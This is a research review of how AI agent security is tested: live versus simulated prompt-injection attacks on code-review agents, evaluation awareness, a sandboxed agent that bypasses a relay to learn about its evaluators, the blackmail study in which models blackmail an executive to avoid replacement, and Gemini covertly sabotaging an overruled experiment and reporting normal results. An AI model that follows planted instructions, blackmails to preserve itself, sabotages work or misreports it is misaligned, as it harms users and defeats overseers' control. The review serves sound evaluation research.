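For each live run, the researchers created a new project, submitted a malicious pull request and let GitHub run the real reviewer. They then checked what had happened to the project and deleted it. They owned all the projects and accounts, so they attacked no one else. They tried 11 attacks on agents from four providers, and at least one serious attack worked against each provider. For Google's agent, they had switched on an option that carries a security warning in Google's documentation, because the default would have kept some secrets from outsiders.

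### What a simulated result is worth

The three simulators work differently. AgentDojo, the benchmark Hofer and colleagues used, scores an attack by checking the state of its simulated applications, as *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes. InjecAgent tests isolated steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). ToolEmu uses a language model to generate the tools' outputs.

The researchers wrote ten attack tasks for code review and combined each with five models and two jobs for the agent, reviewing a change and fixing a failed test. They kept the 69 combinations that all three simulators could run and that had a matching live result. AgentDojo did best:

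| | Worked live | Failed live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Failed in AgentDojo | 10 | 47 | 57 |
| Total | 14 | 55 | 69 |

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on the live system (71.4%) and gave false alarms for 8 of the 55 that didn't (14.5%). Its verdict matched the live result for 51 of the 69 attacks (73.9%).

A likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should change someone's estimate. It compares how often the result occurs among attacks that work live with how often it occurs among attacks that fail live:

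```
attack worked in AgentDojo:   (4/14)  ÷ (8/55)   = 1.96
attack failed in AgentDojo:   (10/14) ÷ (47/55)  = 0.84
```

Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Before any simulation, the odds that one of these attacks would work live were 14 to 55, or a 20% chance. A success in AgentDojo roughly doubles the odds, to 4 to 8, or a 33% chance. A failure lowers them only to 10 to 47, or an 18% chance, so it is weak grounds for dismissing an attack.

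Even the doubling is uncertain. A standard approximation puts the first ratio between about 0.7 and 5.6, and a ratio of 1 would mean that a simulated success did not help predict the live result. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 69 combinations come from only ten tasks, and attacks from the same task tend to work or fail for the same reasons.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu each agreed with the live system on 55 of the 69 attacks (79.7%), more often than AgentDojo did. But every attack failed in both simulators, so they were right about the 55 that failed live and wrong about the 14 that worked. A tester would get the same score by writing "safe" 69 times without running anything. If 95 out of 100 attacks had failed live, that method would have scored 95%.

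A fairer score averages a simulator's accuracy on attacks that work on the live system and its accuracy on attacks that fail there. AgentDojo scores 57%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu score 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Missing files and missing rules

In a typical miss, the agent followed the attacker's instructions both in the simulator and on the live system. When GitHub's machine copies a project's files, a standard component also saves an access token there. On the live system, the agent ran a command that found the token, then published it. In the simulator, the agent ran the same command, but there was no token, so the command returned nothing and the benchmark recorded a failed attack.

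A tester who read the log of such a run, and not just the verdict, could have seen that the model would obey. That would have been a good reason to try the attack on a live system.

The repair also can't be tested in a simulator without the token, because it would make no difference there. It is a one-line change to the set-up that stops the component from saving the token. In a separate live test of nine attacks, this change cut the number that worked from nine to six, and the agent still completed all five of its ordinary review tasks.

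The false alarms came from the opposite problem. GitHub's machine hides some secrets from the commands an agent runs and blocks some connections to outside addresses. The simulators didn't enforce these rules, so an agent could appear to steal data that it couldn't have obtained or sent on the real machine.

Another attack failed because of a GitHub rule unrelated to the agent. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one suggestion was to hide instructions in the error messages of a failed test. This worked all five times when they tried it live from the project owner's account. When they used an outsider's account, the agent never started, because the set-up first checks a piece of information that GitHub leaves blank for outsiders. So a live test can also give a false alarm if the tester has access that a real attacker would lack.

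*AgentCanary* (2026) lists other failures that a simplified environment can hide. For example, an error in one tool can affect the next, or a malicious instruction may take effect only in a particular file format.

### The same instruction by two routes

Coding agents usually look in a project for a file of standing instructions, such as how its owners want code reviewed. The harness gives this file more authority than ordinary text. But an outsider's pull request can add or replace the file, and in the set-ups the researchers tested, the harness loaded the outsider's version before the review began. Nothing in the model's input then showed that the instructions weren't the owner's.

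To measure how much this matters, the researchers sent matching malicious instructions by two routes, once in the configuration file and once in the pull request's description. They did this with nine models and two goals, stealing a credential and getting the reviewer to ignore a flaw:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Worked only through the configuration file | 10 |
| Worked through both | 4 |
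| Worked through neither | 4 |
| Worked only through the description | 0 |

The researchers report this as 10 out of 14 because they leave out Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both attacks by both routes. Each was the newest model tested from its developer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed the configuration file both times.

The wording of the attacks made little difference. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases succeeded when delivered through the configuration file, and none succeeded when delivered through the description.

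This is a serious problem for benchmarks that deliver attacks by only one route. A model could resist every AgentDojo attack planted in a tool's output and still follow the same instructions in a configuration file. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of difference between email and group chat.

The researchers then rebuilt two of the attacks on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They used Claude's coding agent on all three sites and ran each version five times:

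| Goal and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hide a flaw, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Steal a token, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Steal a token, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The attacks through the configuration file carried over perfectly. But someone who had tested whether the description could be used to steal tokens on GitHub and GitLab, with real software and accounts, would have wrongly concluded that Hugging Face was safe from this attack. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description as much authority as the configuration file, though they haven't confirmed this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face set-ups themselves, so these results don't cover the AI products those companies sell.

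### A suite built to expose differences

The suite consisted mostly of tasks on which a simulator was likely to fail, so the 71.4% miss rate doesn't estimate how often benchmarks miss real attacks in general. Six of the ten tasks relied on something that exists only on a live machine, and two relied on something that the live platform blocks. The other two were controls, for which the researchers expected the same result in simulation and on the live system.

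The researchers attribute AgentDojo's misses to attacks that depended on the live machine. If AgentDojo misses all such attacks and catches all the others, its miss rate equals the share of working attacks that depend on the live machine. That share was 10 out of 14 in this suite. If it were one in ten, the same simulator would miss 10% of working attacks. Nobody knows what the share would be for an email assistant.

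None of the three simulators was designed for code review, and the researchers don't present their results as a criticism of simulation in general. A simulator that included the token and the other missing files would have done better.

Results for ToolEmu also show how much an error rate depends on the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that reported a false positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu. In the code review test, ToolEmu's false positive rate was zero, but only because no attack ever worked in the simulation.

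The same review found that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. But the attacks on coding assistants in *QueryIPI* worked less often on the real products than in simulation, so a company can't assume that a simulated success rate is a minimum. A simulator can lack things an attack needs, which makes the rate too low, or things that would stop the attack, which makes it too high. If it lacks both, the direction of the error depends on which has the larger effect.

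### A simulated web and a real browser

Training a model to imitate the environment can make a simulator more realistic. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a language model that predicts what a web page will look like after each click or keystroke. They trained a small web agent in this simulator, then gave it the same 150 form-filling tasks in a real browser. The browser test contained no attacks and measured only whether the agent could do its job, but it still shows how well the simulator predicts what happens on a real page.

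Hashmi and colleagues ran every task three times in each environment and matched up the results:

| Result | Before training | After three rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| Succeeded only in simulation | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| Succeeded only in the browser | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Failed in both | 22.7% | 19.1% |

Before training, only 31% of the attempts that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in the browser, compared with 54% after training. Failure in simulation was a much more reliable predictor, since at least 90% of the attempts that failed in simulation also failed in the browser.

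AgentDojo had the opposite weakness, because its failures carried almost no information. Its imitation of code review was so bare that an attack could fail there because there was nothing to steal. The simulated web was too lenient, so an agent that failed there had little chance in a real browser. Before trusting a simulated failure, a tester needs to know whether the simulator was too lenient or too bare.

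The simulated web also concealed much of the agent's progress. Between the first and second rounds of training, success in the browser rose from 31.8% to 43.6%, while success in simulation slipped from 78.0% to 77.1%. (The browser results varied a lot between repeats, so the true gain may be smaller.)

Part of the leniency came from the grading, because a language model judged the simulated attempts while a strict program checked the forms submitted in the browser. But when Hashmi and colleagues used the same judge on the browser attempts, it wrongly accepted only 7.5% to 10.4% of the failures, too few to explain the whole gap. The simulated web also accepted badly formed commands that the browser rejected, and it sometimes displayed values the agent had never entered. When the agent had to choose the cheapest option that met several conditions, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated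 attempts, but none succeeded in the browser.

Simulated attacks can also fail because the model that imitates the web doesn't always display the attacker's text. When Kimi K3, a strong outside model, played the attacker, the text it requested appeared on the page in only 72% to 81% of attempts. The simulator tended to weaken or omit text that would have made the page implausible. An agent that never saw the attack can therefore look resistant to it.

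Training raised the agent's success rate under attack from 48.1% to 57.5% in simulation. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent would do better in a real browser.

### Copies of fifty services

Other researchers build their copies by hand. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An agent sees the same tool names, descriptions, inputs and reply formats as on the real service. The imitations also save the effects of each action, so a payment changes the account balance. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months.

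Attacks hidden in content the agent read succeeded less often than attacks in its "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. For GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's own agent software, the success rates were 22.2% for content and 83.3% for skills. This fits the live results from GitHub, where the same instructions worked much better in a trusted file than in a description.

Matching the tools one for one does not ensure that results will transfer faithfully to the real services, although Chen and colleagues say it does. GitHub's token and its rule about outsiders determined whether attacks worked, and neither would appear in a list of tool names and reply formats. The published success rates can be used to compare agents inside the platform, but they don't test the platform against the services it copies.

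Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded against one agent, so the rates would be a poor guide to everyday risk even if every copy were perfect.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) shows how developers can check a simulator before relying on it. The researchers recorded 25 successful and 25 failed exchanges with 14 real tools from Lark, a workplace app. For each exchange, they restored the simulator to the state the real app had been in and compared the replies. A simpler simulator, built only from the app's documentation, gave generic error messages where the real app gave specific ones, which could easily change what an agent does next. Fifty exchanges is a small sample for 14 tools, though, and the comparison doesn't measure whether an attack would get the same verdict in the simulator and the real app.

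### The same office, built twice

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how much a result depends on who builds the environment. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 office tasks in which an agent might leak private information by accident, with no attacker involved. In one, the agent must email meeting notes to an outside firm without mentioning that its company is considering suing that firm.

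Each institute built its own version of the 12 tasks and ran the same three models ten times on each. They shared the marking criteria and used the same model as judge. These are the results for the six tasks that Singapore designed:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's version | Fully correct, Korea's version | No leaks, Singapore's version | No leaks, Korea's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
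| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B was the best at completing the tasks in Singapore's version and the worst in Korea's, but it was far better than the others at avoiding leaks in both. Models A and C had similar leak results, and their order switched between the two versions. A buyer could reasonably conclude from either test that Model B leaks the least, but not which model is best at completing the tasks.

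Neither version was a real company's office, so we can't say which was more accurate. Where two imitations of the same office disagree, at least one must be wrong about any particular real office, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

The environment also affected how many of the safety checks could be applied. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked such checks as not applicable. On the tasks Korea designed, 2.5% of Model C's checks were not applicable in Singapore's version, compared with 19.1% in Korea's. Without that figure, readers could mistake an agent that failed at its work for a careful one. InjecAgent and ToolEmu had a similar problem in the code review test, where no attack got far enough to do damage.

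Both institutes used a language model to play the human user, and it sometimes invented details or permissions that weren't in the task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulated users with 451 real people and finds that the simulated ones make an agent's work easier, which inflates its success rate. Real customers may therefore get worse results than either institute measured.

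### Choosing what to test live

A live run typically took one to two minutes, so the GitHub researchers developed some attacks outside the live system. They reconstructed the text that the model would receive, sent it straight to the model and revised the attack after each reply. Each attempt took less than five seconds and showed whether the model would obey. They then ran the most promising version on GitHub to see whether obeying did any harm.

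A company could use a simulator in the same way, to choose which attacks to run live, but it shouldn't choose by the simulator's verdict alone. If it had tested only the 12 attacks that worked in AgentDojo, it would have found four real vulnerabilities and missed ten. Picking 12 of the 69 attacks at random would have found between two and three on average, so the simulator would have helped only a little. The company would probably find more if it also ran every attack where the model followed the attacker's instructions but the simulated tool returned nothing.

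*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes a more gradual move from simulation to real use. Testers would first add faulty tools and unclear situations to the simulator, then run selected tests on private copies of the real applications. Finally, they would test in limited, closely watched real work, with a person approving any action that could do serious damage. Testing on the private copies would catch many of the file and permission problems that the GitHub researchers found, if testers set up the copies like the real product and attacked them from an outsider's account.

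## Do models behave in a test as they do in use?

A private copy of a product can have the right files and permissions and still look staged to the model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. Toy settings are especially prone to this problem because they look so little like ordinary work. For example, a toy inbox may contain only five emails, including one that asks for the company's passwords, which is rare in a real inbox. A model may also recognise a test that uses live execution, since a disposable account has no history and dummy secrets may look fake.

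The resulting error can go in either direction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. Suppose the email company plants an attack in a fake mailbox. If the model recognises the fake and ignores an instruction it would have followed in a real mailbox, the test misses a vulnerability. If it forwards a "confidential" file because the file is obviously invented, the test gives a false alarm. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), for example, a model that thought its task was an artificial test of its abilities then tried methods outside the task's scope.

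### How well models recognise a test

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them whether each came from a test or real use. Li and colleagues report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

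Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on a different set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores partly reflect writing style. In a comparison of six models, all six, including those from other companies, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A tester who compares test transcripts from one model with real transcripts from another could mistake a difference in style for evaluation awareness.

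The researchers also asked the models directly, which an ordinary test doesn't do. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't spot it unprompted. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to calling this ability "awareness". A program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors, and they think that sorting transcripts likewise doesn't show that a model knows whether it is being tested itself.

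Some models do notice that they themselves are being tested, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't find an answer by searching the web, worked out which published test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It did this on two of 1,266 questions and tried to on 16 others.

Testers often look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes. Heidari and colleagues looked for internal and written signs of awareness in six open models. A simple detector that read the models' internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones fairly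 well, with a best score above 0.7 for every model. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one.

The judge's count depended heavily on its marking scale. It found some awareness in about 3% to 6% of answers from the trained versions of Olmo, one of the model families, when it marked from 0 to 3, but in 57% to 67% when it marked from 0 to 100. So a company that finds no mention of a test in its logs has little reason to conclude that the model took the scene to be real.

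### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which testers can run an agent without exposing other systems. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested, in one of their own sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first they blocked all outside connections except the ones OpenClaw needed to reach a language model.

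The agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in another settings file. A single request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand specially trained models, and the agent used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was in a test sandbox.

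After each round, the researchers removed the clues they knew about, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. For example, when they hid the institute's internal addresses behind a relay, the agent bypassed the relay and read the certificates directly.

The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do this during an ordinary task. It does show that hiding an environment's purpose is hard. Removing every detail may not work either, since AISI notes that an empty environment is itself a clue. A tester might do better to add the clutter of a working office, such as old files and half-finished email threads.

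### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The easiest way to check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior is to compare answers that mention a test with answers that don't. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 63.3% when the model brought up the possibility of a test and 36.3% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test causes refusals, because the most blatantly harmful requests may both look most like tests and get the most refusals.

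Researchers can get better evidence by steering the model, which means changing its internal activity while it works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests. The model then took harmful actions more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so its good behaviour in those scenarios had depended partly on recognising the test.

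*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model carried out a harmful task only after the researchers had steered it away from awareness of a test. It also gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a model refused until they steered it towards awareness. However, steering is imprecise and can disrupt other behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues steered one model strongly, it sometimes returned no output.

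Other results suggest that the effect is often small. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of open models in which inserting remarks about a test into a model's reasoning had little effect on its behaviour. They also cite a study in which such remarks raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. But OpenAI says that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Because the evidence is mixed, a company can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness and has to check its own model.

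### The blackmail scenario

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* summarises a much-disputed study of the same name that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers tested whether an agent, with no attacker involved, might harm its own employer to avoid replacement or to achieve a goal.

Researchers gave a model the job of reading all the email at an invented company. The model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. The researchers tested 16 models in similar scenarios. In the main blackmail results, with 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

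thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how the researchers kept adding details until blackmail looked like the only option. The chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the deadline was close. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". The researchers also knew of no real case of such behaviour, and acknowledged that putting so many important facts together may have prompted the model to use them all.

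The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scene was real. It blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the scene was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that the scene was a test. The obvious interpretation is that the model behaves worse when it thinks it is not being tested.

But the model reached these conclusions itself, so whatever led it to call the scene real in one run may also have led it to blackmail. Becoming absorbed in the story, for instance, might cause both. To find out whether the belief affects behaviour, researchers would have to change it while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, as the steering experiments try to do. Both rates are far below the 96% in the main results, so asking the question may also have changed the behaviour, although the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

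Summerfield and colleagues argue that such a contrived scene is weak evidence of how inclined a model is to blackmail people or how common this would be in real use. They also think a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. Nobody would worry if a model told to recommend one dessert wavered after learning that another was better, but a similar conflict between finishing a task and shutting down gets reported as resistance to human control. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is no evidence of how the actor treats friends at home.

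Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the study was meant to show that the behaviour is possible. Mook defended artificial experiments in the same way. Anthropic had trained its models not to behave like this even in unrealistic scenes, so blackmail in any scene showed that the training had failed. This reply justifies the study as a search for failures, but it doesn't show that the 96% is a reliable forecast, and Hubinger didn't claim that it did.

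Nostalgebraist, one of the study's harshest critics, rewrote the scene to resemble a routine change of supplier. According to thezvi, nostalgebraist expected the bad behaviour to disappear, but Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. One line in the model's instructions, about its ability to keep pursuing its goals, had a large effect in the rewritten scene. Lynch says the behaviour in the original study persists without that line.

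The scene's artificiality offers the email company only limited reassurance. Anyone who can send messages to the assistant can put a contrived story in its inbox, so an attacker could in principle recreate the laboratory conditions.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress is hard to interpret if the model has also become better at recognizing the tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes very similar to its test scenes. During that training, the share of test runs in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80%.

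In one scene from the new study, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing essential data with zeros and then reporting a normal result. Of the other 11 models, only one acted covertly, in a single run. Lynch and colleagues developed the scene partly by trying versions on Gemini, so they warn against using the scene to rank models.

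Gemini also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is much smaller than the one in the blackmail study, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and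 these counts serve as a forecast. After the release, the researchers count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Replayed conversations look real to the model. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, both by asking it to classify transcripts and by searching its reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test:

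| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% |

The model showed the fewest signs in the programming test of recognizing that it was being tested, although it could still identify the test every time, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

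The forecasts were useful but uneven. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a rough forecast would get most of their order right. A tougher comparison is with the assumption that rates will not change. The researchers had predicted that replay would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it did so for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It beat the assumption in eight of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor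 of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the software they used for the replay and the software behind ChatGPT. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. As with the missing token in the GitHub tests, using a realistic conversation didn't correct for an unrealistic environment.

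Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. For OpenAI's own coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' replies. This model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past replies and access to read-only network services. When a judge model had to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the imitating model lacked those aids, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

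Outsiders, who can't use OpenAI's private conversations, can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If its customers agreed, the email company could replay their past requests before switching models.

Replay is poorly suited to finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A company also learns little about new attacks from replay, because old conversations contain only what people tried against the old model.

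### Whether awareness affects prompt injection

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether recognising a test changes a model's resistance to prompt injection. The nearest evidence comes from studies of refusals, but these mostly concern harmful requests from the user. To resist an indirect injection, a model must instead ignore instructions planted in third-party text and continue the user's task. Suspecting a test might make the model more likely to detect those instructions, or more likely to follow them because doing so seems harmless.

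In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the success of the attack that told models they were inside a simulation is weak evidence of the second effect. But nobody reported how the same attack did without that claim, and its fake control panel may mostly explain its success.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by planting the same malicious email in two mailboxes, one copied from a consenting user and the other obviously invented. They would run the same model and harness on both many times, keeping the mailbox length and the user's request the same, since either could affect the attack. If the success rates differed, steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested would help show whether that awareness caused the difference.

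## What do an attack success rate and a clean result say about deployment?

If the email company planted the same malicious email in a real mailbox and an invented one, it would be comparing two attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the test measures that quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail one of these conditions.

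### What the rate counts

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an open model. Adding a meaningless suffix to a harmful request, like those that Zou, Wang and colleagues optimised, had a 31% success rate. Changing only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words had an 89% success rate. But the original researchers generated one response per request for the suffix attack and 392 for the other method (eight under each of 49 settings), then kept the highest-scoring of the 392. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

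An attack success rate is often the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked, rather than the share of attempts that worked. Anyone can raise such a rate by making more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to a version of Llama 2. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the jailbreak may have added little to what repeating the unaltered requests could achieve.

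Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine helpfully still gets a worse safety score.

An attack success rate can depend even more on the judge than on the requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Translating the request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looks for refusal phrases and counts anything else as a success, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. The translation attack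 ranked first of the eight under the program and last under the language model. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as a formula:

```
measured rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)
```

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two products, and a judge scores every attempt. On the first product, the judge counts 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those shares are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both products, yet the first looks much safer. Something similar has happened with real models. Judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude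 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models.

For a well-defended product, failed attacks wrongly counted as successes can make up most of the measured attack success rate. If a judge miscounts 2% of failed attacks this way, a product that resists every attack will still have a measured rate of 2%.

A buyer may not be able to find two comparable rates. VentureBeat summarized what the large developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of environment, some of them measured after repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

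### Attacks that an agent starts but doesn't finish

An agent can begin to obey an attacker and then fail to do any harm. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) measures these two stages separately, using working copies of GitLab and a forum like Reddit. The user gives the agent an easy job, such as commenting on a reported problem. The attacker, who can only post as an ordinary member of the site, plants instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting a project or changing the email address on the user's account. A judge model assesses from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent started to pursue the attacker's goal. A program then checks the site to see whether the agent achieved that goal.

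| Model running the agent | Started on the attacker's goal | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (with marked screenshots) | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (calling tools) | 53.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

In one run, the agent opened the account settings as the attacker had instructed, then lost track of the attacker's task and went back to looking for the user's page. Evtimov and colleagues call this protection "security by incompetence". It fades as models improve, because changing an email address for an attacker takes the same skills as changing it for the user. There was already a sign of this in 2025, when OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, finished about one in five of the attacks it started, compared with about one in twelve for GPT-4o.

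Later agents are much better at completing the attacker's task. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop computer. When the researchers placed the agents directly in front of the malicious text, one agent attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases, but none completed it in more than 66.2%. In a more realistic test, agents had to find their own way from the start of the user's task. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the attacker's task in 83% of cases, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. Liao and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 has more advanced defences. A more capable agent therefore isn't necessarily more dangerous, but the improvement has to come from its defences.

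An agent may also avoid an attack by never reading it. In early experiments, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page that contained the malicious text, so they started some tests there. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) identifies a similar gap in WASP, where an agent can post the comment "we are working on it" without reading the description where the attack is hidden. Testers should report such runs separately because they don't show whether the agent would resist the attack.

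Papers that cite these results can easily leave out the distinction between starting an attack and finishing it. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", without mentioning that the 86% includes attacks the agent only started. But researchers sometimes have a good reason to count an unfinished attack as a success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does so to be cautious when testing a defence, since a defence that stops an agent from starting an attack will still work when the agent becomes more skilful.

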